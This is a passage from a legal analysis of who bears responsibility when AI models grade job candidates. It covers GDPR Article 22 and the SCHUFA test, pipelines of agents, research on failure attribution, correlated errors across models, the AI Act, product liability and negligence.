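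The argument is most persuasive when the prompt is short. If a developer writes only "grade this candidate from one to ten", the model supplies nearly all the criteria. The provider chose the training data and rewarded some kinds of answer over others, and those choices may affect the grade more than anything the developer did. In *IAB Europe*, the Court accepted that an organisation can help determine the means of processing through general rules written in advance. A court that wanted to protect candidates effectively could treat a model's built-in preferences in much the same way.

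On the other side, the provider did not decide to have this candidate graded. It did not set the question, pick the vacancy or ask for the CV, and it knows the candidate only from the text in the prompt. It also cannot invite the candidate to an interview. SCHUFA could not grant OQ a loan either, but it could correct its file on her and send out a better score, whereas the provider usually has no file to correct.

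The gap is also smaller than it was in SCHUFA. OQ's bank could not recalculate her score with different data, but the developer can send the CV to the model again with the CV gap filled in. It would have to run each version repeatedly, because a model's replies vary. If the average grade was 3.4 over 50 runs with the CV gap and 6.1 over 50 runs without it, the developer could tell the candidate that the CV gap lowered the average grade by 2.7 points. In Dun & Bradstreet, the Court suggested that this kind of comparison could be an adequate explanation. The developer can make the comparison without the provider's trade secrets, as long as the same version of the model is still available.

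Under Article 28, a controller's contract with a processor must also require the processor to help respond to people's requests, as far as possible, and to provide the information the controller needs to show compliance. SCHUFA and the bank were separate controllers, so the law did not require such a contract between them.

The CJEU also worried about circumvention. The SCHUFA test prevents this in chain B even if the provider and the developer are both processors. The grading is then the employer's own automated processing, and if the recruiter draws strongly on the grade, the grade itself can be the employer's decision. The Austrian employment service case showed that the test can apply without a second company. The candidate would have only one company to ask, and that company can reconsider the rejection.

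Making the provider a controller would also lead it to examine far more personal data than it does as a processor. To meet its duties, it would have to search all the prompts it receives for those that grade people, work out which of those people are candidates, and inform them.

When the provider sells general access to its model, the argument against covering it is stronger. It is weakest when the model itself is flawed, for example if the model tends to mark down everyone with a foreign degree. Repeated tests could reveal the pattern but not what in the training caused it, and the developer using the model could only try to work around it. Advocate General Pikamäe argued in SCHUFA that a claim against the credit agency deals with an error at its source. The same reasoning applies here, but it is a reason to give providers duties over the quality of their models, which is different from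 making them the controller of each candidate's grade.

### What authorities have written about agents

Data protection authorities still read the word "decision" broadly. The EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) do not rule out that showing someone particular content through an online platform's recommender system is a decision under Article 22, especially when it can have serious consequences. If a choice of posts can qualify, a grade that keeps someone from an interview should easily qualify. But a platform chooses what to show its users for its own reasons, so the guidelines offer little help with a provider that works for somebody else.

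The AEPD's guidance addresses roles directly. The agency published it on 18 February 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *AEPD publishes guidance on Agentic Artificial Intelligence from a data protection perspective* (2026). Its method is to ask what the relationship would be if the organisation used the same outside service without an agent. It then works through several situations:

- A service that receives no personal data and cannot link the request to a user has no role under data protection law.
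- A service that receives personal data as part of the organisation's processing is a processor.
- A company that supplies the whole agent as a service is also a processor, as far as it handles personal data within the organisation's original processing.
- When an agent passes personal data to an organisation with its own reasons for having them, such as a clinic's agent sending treatment costs to an insurer, both are controllers.

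None of these answers depends on how much a service's output influences the result. If a bank's agent asked a credit agency for a score and then had a language model draft a recommendation, the agency would be a controller and the model's provider a processor, even if the bank gave more weight to the recommendation than to the score.

The method is weaker when the agent replaces skilled judgement. Without an agent, the employer in chain B might have hired a recruitment consultant to assess the candidates. The consultant could have been a processor or a controller, depending on how much freedom it had and its use of its own data. The result of the comparison therefore still depends on who chose the criteria.

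The AEPD places most of the duties on the organisation that uses the agent. That organisation must document where data go and what role each outside company has, review the terms of service, and check whether a supplier wants to use the data for other purposes, such as retraining a model. If the processing could seriously affect people, the organisation may also have to collect evidence beyond the paperwork, for example by running tests. Under the guidance, using an agent does not always involve an Article 22 decision. An agent that rejects applicants probably makes such a decision, but one that picks out events for employees based on their declared interests does not.

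The UK regulator, the ICO, is less definite. Its January 2026 report lists the difficulty of assigning controller and processor roles along the supply chain among the novel risks of agents. *Data protection and privacy risks*, a chapter of that report, rejects the idea that an agent can itself be responsible. Developers and deployers may not fully control what an agent does, but they still decide whether to deploy it and how much risk to accept. The chapter gives the example of a lettings company whose agent uses incorrect information to assess a prospective tenant. If a future agent could choose freely among many sources, the company might struggle to find the original error and correct everything that followed from it.

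The ICO also expects suppliers to have good governance before they sell an agent and to make sure that the agent suits their customers and the customers' tasks. Inside Privacy's *ICO Shares Early Views on Agentic AI Data Protection* infers that the burden may fall on suppliers, but notes that the ICO's report expressly does not set formal expectations. The passage on suppliers also does not make them controllers, because a supplier can have a duty to sell something suitable without deciding why its customer uses it.

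The regulator, now called the Information Commission, has since turned to the largest foundation-model providers. Jameson's *Mind the gap* reports that on 8 October 2026 it announced that these providers had committed to improving data protection, set out what it expects of developers, and opened a call for evidence on agents. The topics include transparency, lawful grounds and people's rights. A provider can have all these duties for its own training and services without being the controller for an employer's decisions to reject job applicants.

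*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) explains that, under the AI Act, an agent built on another company's model involves two regulated objects, the model and the system. The model's provider has duties regarding the model, while the agent's provider and deployer have separate duties regarding the system. Each company can tell from its own product which rules apply, without first establishing who determined the purposes of the processing. The paper associates Article 22 of the GDPR with agents that screen CVs, rank candidates and draft rejection e-mails, whatever their technical design.

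Companies want more certainty about how the GDPR and the AI Act fit together. At a conference discussion covered in IAPP's *Joint guidelines on GDPR-AI Act interplay to come soon, EDPS says*, Anahita Valakche of Microsoft said the company often fine-tunes several models and combines them into systems that interact with other systems. She asked regulators to clarify what obligations an upstream provider has to a deployer. The European Commission and the European Data Protection Board are preparing joint guidelines, and IAPP's *A view from Brussels* reported in 2026 that they could adopt the final version by the end of that year.

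### What usage policies change

Several model providers' usage policies cover decisions like the one in chain B. OpenAI's policies of October 2025 prohibit customers from automating high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas, including employment, housing and credit, without human review. Google's generative AI policy, as revised in December 2024, requires human supervision for automated decisions that could seriously harm people's rights in fields such as employment and finance. Anthropic's policy of September 2025 requires a qualified professional to review the output in fields that include hiring, and requires disclosure that AI was involved. These conditions apply only to consumer-facing uses, so it is unclear whether they cover a screening tool that a developer sells to employers.

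Such terms do little to settle whether a grade is a decision, because the SCHUFA test depends on what recipients do with a score, not on what a contract requires. A required human review also does not affect whether the "solely" condition is met, because that condition concerns only the scoring itself. An employer could follow OpenAI's policy fully, with a recruiter approving every rejection, and the grade could still play a determining role.

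The terms could make a practical difference if they reduced reliance. A bare requirement of "human review" is unlikely to reduce it much, since participants in the University of Washington experiment read the CVs themselves and still mostly followed one-sided recommendations. A provider could instead require recruiters to make a provisional decision before they see the grade. It would then have to check compliance, which is difficult when the prompt contains only a CV and a request for a number.

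Even after *IAB Europe*, stricter terms probably add little risk that the provider becomes a joint controller, although they give it more say over how its customers process data. A rule against unreviewed rejections limits what an employer may do with a grade, but the employer still decides whether to grade candidates and for what purpose. The provider would come closer to joint control if it told employers which candidate data to submit and which qualities to assess, and if it had its own interest in the results.

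Contracts also usually state which company is the controller and which is the processor. These labels are useful evidence of what the parties intended, but who actually makes the choices prevails over what the contract says. If a provider calls itself a processor but uses candidates' CVs to build its own ranking of job seekers, it is a controller for that ranking. An employer that buys the ranking and rejects nearly everyone near the bottom would have much the same relationship with the provider as OQ's bank had with SCHUFA.

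## What happens to the test when outputs pass through agents and long pipelines?

In chain B, one model graded the candidate once, and a recruiter acted on the grade. In a more automated version of the product, five steps separate the CV from the refusal, and no recruiter sees the application. The employer wants a supply planner with three years' experience. The candidate worked as a planner from March 2021 to December 2023, two years and ten months.

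An extraction model turns the CV into a table that accepts only whole years, so the model records 34 months as 2 years. A rating model from a different provider compares the table with the employer's requirements and returns 8 out of 10. It would have returned 9 if the table had shown 34 months. An agent then searches for the candidate's former employer to confirm the dates, finds only a notice that the company has closed, and marks the dates as unconfirmed. The software deducts a point for that, leaving 7, and rejects the candidate because the cut-off is 8. Another agent writes and sends the refusal.

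| Step | Result | Who chose what |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting facts | "2" years | The developer chose the model and the whole-year field |
| Rating | 8 out of 10 | The employer wrote the requirements; the developer wrote the prompt and chose the model; the model's provider trained it |
| Looking up more information | Dates unconfirmed | The developer set the task and the search tool; the agent generated the search terms |
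| Applying the rule | 8 − 1 = 7, below the cut-off | The developer chose the deduction; the employer chose the cut-off |
| Sending the refusal | E-mail sent | The developer built the feature; the employer switched it on |

The candidate would have passed if the table had shown months, if the agent had confirmed the dates, if the developer had not included the deduction, or if the employer had set the cut-off at 7. Each of these is a but-for cause, so the but-for test does not single out one company. A rejection that had several sufficient causes may have no but-for cause at all.

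### A seven can pass or fail

The ratings rank the candidates, but the employer decides how far down the list to go. A candidate with a final rating of 7 passes if the cut-off is 6 and is rejected if it is 8. Suppose 400 people apply, of whom 100 end up with 8 or more, 180 with 6 or 7, and 120 with less. A cut-off of 8 passes 100 people, and a cut-off of 6 passes 280. The software follows the rating for all 400 under either rule, yet the employer's choice of cut-off changes the outcome for 180 of them, or 45 per cent.

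The SCHUFA case had the same problem, although the CJEU did not discuss it. The Wiesbaden court had found that banks refuse people with "insufficient" scores, and somebody has to decide which scores are insufficient. If the bank's threshold did not stop the score from being a decision, the employer's cut-off probably does not stop the rating from being one. But calling the rating "the decision" leaves out the employer's choice of cut-off, which mattered just as much to this candidate.

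How the employer arrived at the cut-off of 8 also matters. If the developer ships the product with that cut-off and most employers never change it, the developer has supplied both the rating and the rule. If the employer raised the cut-off from 6 because it had too many applicants, the employer contributed much more to the decision.

Some employers have no fixed cut-off and interview the twenty candidates with the highest ratings. A rating of 7 might then be enough in a quiet week and far too low a month later. The developer could explain the rating perfectly and still be unable to tell the candidate what rating would have been enough, because that depended on who else applied.

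### Five links at 95 per cent

Reliance can also weaken along a pipeline. Suppose a first model recommends accepting or rejecting a candidate, and five further links each follow the recommendation they receive in 95 per cent of cases. If $p$ is the probability that a link follows the previous one and $k$ is the number of links, the first recommendation passes through all of them unchanged with probability

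$$p^k = 0.95^5 \approx 0.77$$

The figure assumes that departures at different links are independent. The first recommendation would pass through unchanged in 95 per cent of cases if all the links departed in the same difficult 5 per cent, and in 75 per cent if no two links ever departed in the same case. A link can also reverse an earlier reversal and restore the original answer, so with independent departures the final answer matches the first in about 80 per cent of cases.

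The calculation also assumes that every step can change the answer in either direction. Hiring software often works differently, because no later step considers a rejected candidate. The first model's rejections are then final, and later steps can reverse only its acceptances. Binns and Veale's warning about early steps that close off outcomes applies to this kind of pipeline.

A court would have to decide which two points to compare. Each link follows the one before it 95 per cent of the time, so comparing neighbours suggests that every link draws strongly on the previous one, and almost every intermediate output might then be a decision. The first recommendation agrees with the final result 77 to 80 per cent of the time, which is a weaker case for calling it a decision. This second comparison fits Article 22 better, because the article concerns effects on a person, and the candidate is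 affected by the refusal rather than by what one model passes to another.

Neither comparison works for the number 2 in the candidate's table, because it is not a recommendation and so has no agreement rate to calculate. The only available test is to change the 2 to 34 months, rerun the later steps, and see whether the result changes.

### Several models behind one rating

Some products use a router, which is software that sends each request to one of several models, perhaps a cheap one for short CVs and a more expensive one for long CVs. Each candidate's rating comes entirely from one model, even if that model handles only 70 per cent of the CVs. If nobody recorded which model rated a candidate, neither the candidate nor a court can find out which provider's model it was.

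Other products average several ratings. Suppose three models return 9, 8 and 6. Their average is 7.67, below a cut-off of 8. One more point from any of the three would have raised the average to 8, so the result can't be attributed to the 6 alone.

None of this has to concern the candidate as long as one company is responsible for the combined rating. The natural company to ask is the developer, which chose the router, the models and the averaging, or the employer if the developer works only on the employer's behalf. It is harder to hold a model's provider responsible, because the provider's share depends on choices the developer can change overnight.

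### When the refusal is automated too

No human took part in the supply planner's refusal, so Article 22 can apply to the employer directly. The SCHUFA test matters only for deciding whether the rating is also a decision.

If the developer's rating is itself a decision and the developer is a separate controller, there are two decisions and both companies have duties. An exception for one decision does not automatically cover the other. For example, if an employer's application form asks candidates for explicit consent but does not mention the developer's rating, that consent is unlikely to cover the rating.

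The two companies would also give different explanations. The developer could say that 34 months of experience would have raised the rating from 8 to 9. The employer could say that the candidate ended up with 7 and needed 8. The candidate needs both explanations to see that ten more months of experience would have gotten them the interview.

Similarly, an objection can succeed with one company without fixing the problem at the other. The developer might correct the rating after the employer has filled the job. Or a recruiter might read the CV and invite the candidate to an interview, while the developer keeps the old rating and uses it for the next employer.

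The CJEU's concern about circumvention has less force in this pipeline because the employer has not put an employee at the end to avoid Article 22. Treating the rating as a separate decision helps the candidate most when the developer reuses it for other vacancies, because objecting to one employer's refusal would not correct the rating.

### Finding the step that went wrong

Computer scientists have studied a related problem called failure attribution, in which they try to identify the agent and the step responsible when a multi-agent system fails at a task. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark called Who&When, built from 184 failures in 127 systems. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the responsible agent and the decisive error, defined as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success.

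Zhang and colleagues then gave the logs to language models. The best method for naming the agent was right in 53.5 per cent of cases. A different method was best at finding the step, and it was right in 14.2 per cent. On the longest logs, which had 93 to 130 steps, accuracy in finding the step fell to nearly zero.

Later methods do much better on the same failures. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) first maps which steps used information from which earlier ones, then traces how suspicious steps affected the outcome. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) works backwards from the final result and selects the steps that contributed to it. Luo, Ling and Fang also tested it on 1,140 longer records, averaging 156 steps. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collects 220 other failures with much more complete records. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains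 a small model on labelled failures, some that occurred naturally and some that researchers created by inserting an error.

| Study | Failures | Right agent or component | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, best of each | Who&When | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Deng and colleagues | Who&When | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Luo and colleagues | Who&When | 69.6% | 46.2% |
| Luo and colleagues, best step result | Long records | 52.3% | 23.6% |
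| Chen and colleagues | Natural, complete records | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Duan and colleagues | Inserted errors | | 90.9% |
| Duan and colleagues | Natural, complete records | | 27.1% |

In some of these tests, the model looking for the error also received the correct answer to the original task, which makes mistakes easier to spot. No such answer is available for a decision like whether to interview a candidate. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) withheld the answers in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*. Their method found the step where the error occurred in 50.0 per cent of the Who&When failures from automatically assembled systems and 32.8 per cent of those from a hand-built one.

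The 90.9 per cent result comes from Who&When Pro, a later benchmark. *ReCast* (2026) explains that the benchmark was built by inserting one error into each successful run and keeping only the runs that then failed. This method firmly establishes what caused each failure, but the insertion can leave traces. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) reports that in one of the agent systems, the steps after the inserted error contained no written reasoning, so choosing the last step with reasoning found the error 99.7 per cent of the time. The results on natural failures are a better guide to what an investigator could expect from a real hiring system.

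Even natural failures can make a method look better than it is. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, studied customer service agents that mostly failed by giving up too early. A rule that always named the last step agreed with the labels 67 to 96 per cent of the time. When the researchers replayed the runs to find a step that had made success impossible, they found one in only 66 of 596 failures.

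Experts also disagree about which step is responsible for a failure. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts independently labelled 289 runs and differed in up to about 60 per cent of cases. One expert might expect an agent to search the web first, while another would accept an attempt to solve the problem with code. The paper concludes that many failures have several reasonable explanations, and that benchmarks with a single correct label understate how well language models do.

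Some of the disagreement is about duties rather than facts. Suppose the extraction model misreads a CV, and a later agent assigned to check the table against the CV misses the mistake. Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, the extraction model is responsible because its mistake came first. Under Chen and colleagues' definition, the checking agent is responsible because the system could still recover until that agent failed to do its job. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) adds that a checker should not become responsible for an error just because it could have caught it, if nobody had assigned it that check. A court would recognise this reasoning, but it means that identifying "the responsible agent" in these benchmarks already involves a judgement about what each agent should have done.

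Even if an investigator concludes that the lookup agent caused a rejection, that does not identify the company responsible, because the fault could lie in the provider's model, the developer's instructions or the search tool. An investigator can also name the right agent but get the reason wrong. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) found that GPT-4o, given whole logs from the hand-built system in Who&When, identified the right agent in about 60 per cent of cases but the right step in only 7 per cent.

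The supply planner's case raises a more basic problem because nothing in it clearly failed. The extraction model filled in the field as instructed, the lookup agent reported what it found, and the software applied its rules. A search for the decisive error might find none, although several elements determined the result. Article 22 applies to decisions from systems that work as intended as well as to faulty ones, so the useful technical question is what would have changed the refusal.

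### Rerunning the pipeline

In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue that reading a transcript cannot distinguish a cause from something that merely happened alongside it, so an investigator should restore the system to an earlier point, change only the suspected cause and run it again.

Restoring the system exactly is difficult. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools sometimes failed at random. When they restored the states, the continuation differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 when tools failed rarely, and in 20 when they failed more often. Yet five restored copies of each state always agreed with one another. The saved files had left out the position in the random number sequence, and adding it made all 24 match the original. A developer who reruns a rejection five times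 and gets the same result each time has therefore not shown that the first run went the same way.

*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) works with probabilities instead. It has the same model regenerate a step many times and measures how much the range of outcomes shifts. When steps interact, it uses Shapley values, which assign each step a share of the effect equal to its average contribution across every order in which the steps could be added. Pakhomov and Nijkamp note that its validation so far covers only two artificial examples.

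Shapley values are appealing for dividing responsibility because their shares add up to the whole effect, unlike Chockler and Halpern's degrees, but the shares depend on which factors are counted. In the planner's case, the rounded years and the unconfirmed dates would each get half, since neither led to rejection without the other. If the court also counts the deduction and the cut-off as things that could have been different, each of the four gets a quarter. The developer could therefore halve the share of its whole-year field by persuading the court to count those two factors.

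### Who has the logs

Chen and colleagues recorded the instructions and other input each agent received, its output, its exchanges with tools, and the design and settings of the system. Their main method found the right component in 66 per cent of cases and the right step in 30 per cent. When they removed the inputs and the information about the system, leaving little more than the outputs, the figures fell to 54 and 17 per cent. They also estimate that at least 21 per cent of the original Who&When failures cannot be reliably attributed from outputs alone.

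Several companies would hold the equivalent records for the supply planner:

| Record | Likely holder |
|---|---|
| CV, job requirements and refusal e-mail | Employer |
| Extracted table, prompts, ratings and deduction rule | Developer |
| Cut-off on the day of the refusal | Employer or developer |
| Exact model version and settings | Provider, and the developer if it saved them |
| Choice of model for this CV | Developer or the company that runs the router |
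| Search terms and the pages found | Developer, if it saved copies before the pages changed |

Thirty experts who met in Valencia in March 2026 identified this division as a central problem. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) reports their conclusion that a human supervisor may see only the final output, while another company controls the logs needed to understand it. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that agents widen existing information gaps between model providers, system providers and deployers, and that the AI Act's disclosure duties do not adequately deal with this.

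Keeping everything also puts privacy at risk. A complete log of the planner's application contains the CV, the results of searches about the candidate, and perhaps other people's details from the same web pages. Jenkins and colleagues call the conflict between tracing errors and protecting privacy a paradox. They suggest layered audit trails, role-based access, and different retention periods for routine data and evidence. A candidate could then see their own table and ratings, while only an authority could open the full prompts.

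The candidate needs much less than a complete causal history to get an explanation. If the developer has kept the table, the prompt, the model version and the rules, it can rerun the application with 34 months, even if nobody can agree which component was "responsible".

Failure attribution is also more reliable across many cases than in a single case. Zhang and colleagues found that all three of their methods identified the agent that made the most decisive errors in the hand-built system, although they were often wrong about particular cases. A data protection authority could therefore use such a method to learn which part of a product needs attention, even if the method is too inaccurate to settle one candidate's complaint.

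### The same model at many employers

A long pipeline can reduce a model's influence on a single rejection. But if many employers use the same model, a small influence at each of them can add up to a large effect on who gets rejected everywhere.

Suppose 10,000 qualified people apply to the same ten employers, and each employer rejects half of them independently of the others. About ten people will get rejections from all ten employers, because 10,000 × 0.5¹⁰ is 9.8. Then all ten employers adopt the same model, which marks down 1,000 of the applicants for something irrelevant, such as an unusual CV layout. Each employer still rejects half of all applicants, but the chance of rejection at each one rises to 70 per cent for those 1,000 people and falls to about 48 per cent for everyone else.

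| Group | Rejected by any one employer | Rejected by all ten |
|---|---|---|
| All 10,000, without the model | 50% | About 10 people |
| The 1,000 marked down | 70% | About 28 people |
| The other 9,000 | 48% | About 6 people |

The net change at each employer is 200 more rejections in one group and 200 fewer in the other, or 4 per cent of outcomes. This is weak evidence that any employer relies heavily on the model. Yet the number of people rejected by every employer more than triples, and the people marked down are 29 times as likely as before to be among them.

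If the employers used ten models that marked down different people at random, the effect would disappear. Whether buying from different providers helps therefore depends on how often their models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models using two public leaderboards and a CV-screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Two models choosing at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question would agree a third of the time.

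Models from the same provider or with the same architecture made more similar errors. But the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different providers. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, likewise found that models' mistakes become more similar as their capabilities grow. Employers that each look for the most accurate model may therefore end up with similar errors without coordinating. Correlated errors also make a second model less useful for checking the first one's rating.

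These results do not show how many real candidates get rejected everywhere. Agreement on wrong answers to test questions is only indirect evidence about hiring, and employers have different vacancies, prompts and cut-offs, which make their results less alike. Human recruiters are not independent either. If most of them already distrust an unusual CV, a shared model adds less to the problem than the ten-employer example suggests, and a model that does not penalise unusual CVs might reduce it.

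Article 22 is poorly suited to this kind of harm because it applies to one decision at a time, and at 4 per cent most refusals would have happened anyway. A group claim like Mobley's fits better.

Someone would still have to collect the evidence. Each employer sees only its own rejections, and the model's provider may see the prompts but usually not who got an interview. A developer that sells to all ten employers could count the candidates they all rejected, but if the employers bought from ten different developers, no company in the chain would have the figures.

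## Which other grounds could make a provider responsible?

Under a determinative influence test, a company's duties depend on what other people do with its output. Other laws base duties on the company's own conduct, such as the purpose it built a system for or the words its system published. These laws can apply to an upstream company even if its output didn't determine the decision, and may not apply even if it did.

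### Role and intended purpose

The AI Act places most duties for a high-risk system on the company that puts it on the market, which it calls the "provider". In chain B, the provider is the application developer.

Another company can become the provider under Article 25 if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that the system becomes high-risk. These conditions appear in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended Act. Suppose an employer subscribes to a general chatbot, and its recruiters paste in CVs and ask for a ranking. The employer has probably given the chatbot a new, high-risk purpose, so it would take on a provider's duties, including risk management and technical documentation. The chatbot company would no longer count as the provider of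 that system.

The original company would still have to help. In the July 2026 amendments, the European Parliament and Council spelled out that it must provide enough documentation to assess compliance, describe known limitations and failures, and give technical access for testing. These duties don't apply if the company has clearly specified that its system is not to become a high-risk one. A sentence in the usage policy might be enough, even if the company knows that many customers ignore it.

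The duty on suppliers of models has no such exception. Under Article 25(4), the developer and the company that supplies its model must agree in writing on the information and technical access the developer needs to comply. The amendments also added fines for breaching these duties to cooperate. Free and open-source components are exempt unless they are general-purpose models. A company that publishes the weights of such a model could find this duty hard to meet, because it may never learn who has downloaded them.

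Article 53 applies to a general-purpose model whatever its customers use it for. The model's provider must give developers enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do and to meet their own duties. Providers of openly licensed models with public weights are exempt from this duty, unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk.

The amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Article 25 will apply to hiring and credit systems from 2 December 2027. Article 53 has applied since August 2025, though providers whose models were on the market before then have until August 2027 to comply.

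These rules help the developer more than the candidate. The developer might learn from the documentation that the model's ratings vary with the layout of a CV, but it won't show why a particular candidate got a three. Neither article gives the candidate a right to see the documentation.

Agents make the roles harder to separate. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act assumes clearly separated roles and stable systems. If an agent remembers past hires and gradually starts to favour similar candidates, someone has to decide whether the developer planned for this behaviour or whether it is a substantial modification, and if it is a modification, who made it. Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if their behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace.

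### Defect and control

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) makes manufacturers pay for harm caused by defective products, whether or not anyone was careless. It treats software as a product, including software that customers use over the internet, and treats providers of AI systems as manufacturers. EU countries must put the new rules into national law by 9 December 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*, and the rules cover products marketed from that date.

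The directive compensates for death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not for a refused loan or a lost interview. Under its recitals, purely financial loss, privacy infringements and discrimination are not sufficient grounds by themselves. Injury includes medically recognised psychological harm, but a rejected candidate who became ill would still have to show that the product lacked the safety the public is entitled to expect, a standard poorly suited to a hiring grade.

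The directive is better suited to medical software. Suppose a hospital uses a triage product that a developer built on a foundation model. The product rates a man with chest pain as non-urgent, the nurse follows the rating, and in the waiting room he has a heart attack that timely treatment would have prevented. He can claim against the developer. If the model itself was defective, he can also claim against its provider as the manufacturer of a component. The provider has a defence if the defect came from the triage product's design, such as a prompt that told the model to ignore the patient's age.

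It is less clear whether a wrong rating is a defect in the software or just wrong information, which the directive does not treat as a product. In 2021 the CJEU decided, under the old rules, that wrong advice in a health column did not make a newspaper a defective product. The column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. Unlike the newspaper, the triage software works out a new rating for each patient, and according to the recitals, software can cause damage "through its execution". A chatbot that repeats a mistake from an article is a harder case.

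The patient has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier in several ways:

- A court presumes a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose evidence it has to disclose, or if the product breaches mandatory safety requirements, for example because it lacks legally required means of logging.
- It presumes the causal link if a defect typically causes that kind of damage.
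- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the patient only has to show that a defect, or its role in causing the damage, is likely. The patient does not have to explain how the AI works.

The manufacturer can rebut all of these presumptions.

Having a nurse approve every rating would give the developer little protection. Warnings do not make a defective product safe, and foreseeable use includes what people do when they aren't concentrating. Given the research on automation bias, the developer could hardly argue that a busy nurse following the screen was unforeseeable. A contract with the hospital would not help either, because companies cannot use one to exclude or limit their liability to injured people (Product Law Perspective, 2026).

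A court still has to decide what counts as a defect in a system that everyone expects to make some mistakes. If the software misses two heart attacks in 100 and nurses working alone miss five, it may well be as safe as the public can expect, even though it harmed this patient. The rating determined what happened to him whether or not the software was defective.

The directive also bases responsibility partly on control. A manufacturer that can still update its software after the sale remains responsible for it, and most providers of hosted models can do this. Someone else who substantially modifies a product can become the manufacturer of the modified version, so a customer that fine-tunes a model could become a manufacturer too. The directive does not apply to open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product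 is liable for the software's defects.

### Reliance that a company could foresee

Negligence law has long dealt with firms whose opinions other people act on. In 2014, the Full Court of the Federal Court of Australia decided *ABN AMRO Bank NV v Bathurst Regional Council*, a case about the rating agency Standard & Poor's. ABN AMRO had created complicated debt securities and paid the agency to rate them, and the agency gave them its highest rating, AAA. Local councils in New South Wales bought the securities in 2006 and lost more than 90 per cent of their money within about two years.

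The court held that the agency owed the councils a duty of care, even though they had no contract with it. The agency knew that investors would rely on the rating, which was produced for that purpose, and the councils could not realistically have repeated the analysis. The agency had also taken an important assumption about market volatility from the bank without checking it properly. Its disclaimers did not protect it from liability.

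The agency could foresee who would rely on its opinion, for what kind of transaction and up to roughly what amount. English law also gives weight to this. In *Caparo Industries v Dickman* (1990), the House of Lords held that a company's auditors owed no duty to an investor who used the audited accounts to plan a takeover. The auditors had not prepared the accounts for that purpose, and it was not enough that they could have foreseen someone using them that way. A provider of general access to a model can similarly argue that it did not supply the model for hiring, unless it advertises the model to recruiters or helps them set it up.

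Unlike in the Australian case, the output in chains A and B harms someone other than the company that relies on it. *Spring v Guardian Assurance* (1994) is closer to these chains. An insurance company carelessly wrote a damning reference about a former salesman, and another insurer refused to take him on. The House of Lords held that the author of a reference can owe a duty of care to the person it describes. A credit score and the developer's grade in chain B are similar to a reference, because each describes a person to a business that will use the description to decide about them. The foundation-model provider looks much less like the author of a reference.

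One of the judges in *Spring* also thought the salesman had to show only that he lost a reasonable chance of the job because of the reference, not that he would otherwise have got it. This would help the rejected candidate a good deal, because a grade can lower someone's chances without determining the result.

A negligence claim fails if nobody was careless, and a single bad reply does not prove that the model's provider was careless. The law also differs between countries. German tort law, for example, seldom compensates purely financial loss caused by carelessness outside a contract.

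### Authorship of the output

Google's search engine shows AI-written summaries along with its usual links. In January 2026, a search for a publisher's online shop together with the German word for "scam" produced a summary that began by confirming the suspicion, connected the publisher with unrelated companies, and accused it of luring customers into subscription traps. Google's autocomplete had suggested the search term.

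On 28 May 2026 a Munich regional court, LG München I (2026), ordered Google to stop making most of these statements. German courts require a search engine to act on ordinary search results only after someone has pointed out an obvious violation, but the Munich judges held Google directly responsible because they regarded the summary as Google's own statement. The system had evaluated the search results, presented them in its own words and order, and added connections that none of the linked pages contained. Google had also introduced the system and offered it to users, and only Google could influence its algorithms.

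Google argued that readers could check the links and knew not to trust AI-generated text blindly. The judges replied that someone who makes a statement is usually liable for it even if further research would disprove it. The summary was complete in itself and contained no hint that it might be unreliable. The judges also found a gap in protection much like the one in the SCHUFA case. The publisher could not sue the linked websites, because they had never made the claims, so limiting Google's duty to obvious violations would have left some false statements without a remedy.

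Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, regards the falsehood as ordinary but the theory of liability as unusual. The theory does not depend on influence, so the publisher did not have to show that any customer had believed the summary. It also did not have to prove fault, because it sought an order to stop the statements rather than damages. The ruling is an interim injunction from a court of first instance, so other courts may rule differently.

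In this case, Google made the model, built the product and published the result. In chain B, different companies do these things. The judges' point about who offers the system to users would make the developer responsible, because its name is on the product. Their point about influence over the algorithms would place some of the responsibility on the foundation-model provider. The first point seems stronger, because the judges asked how a reasonable user would understand the statement, and a recruiter who sees a three on the developer's screen will probably attribute it to the developer.

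A grade is also more like an opinion than a factual claim. LG München I held that opinions deserve less protection when they rest on untrue facts. By that reasoning, a candidate might be able to challenge a grade of three based on a misread employment date, but not one based on an accurate reading of the CV and a strict view of career gaps.

### Advice that a human took into account

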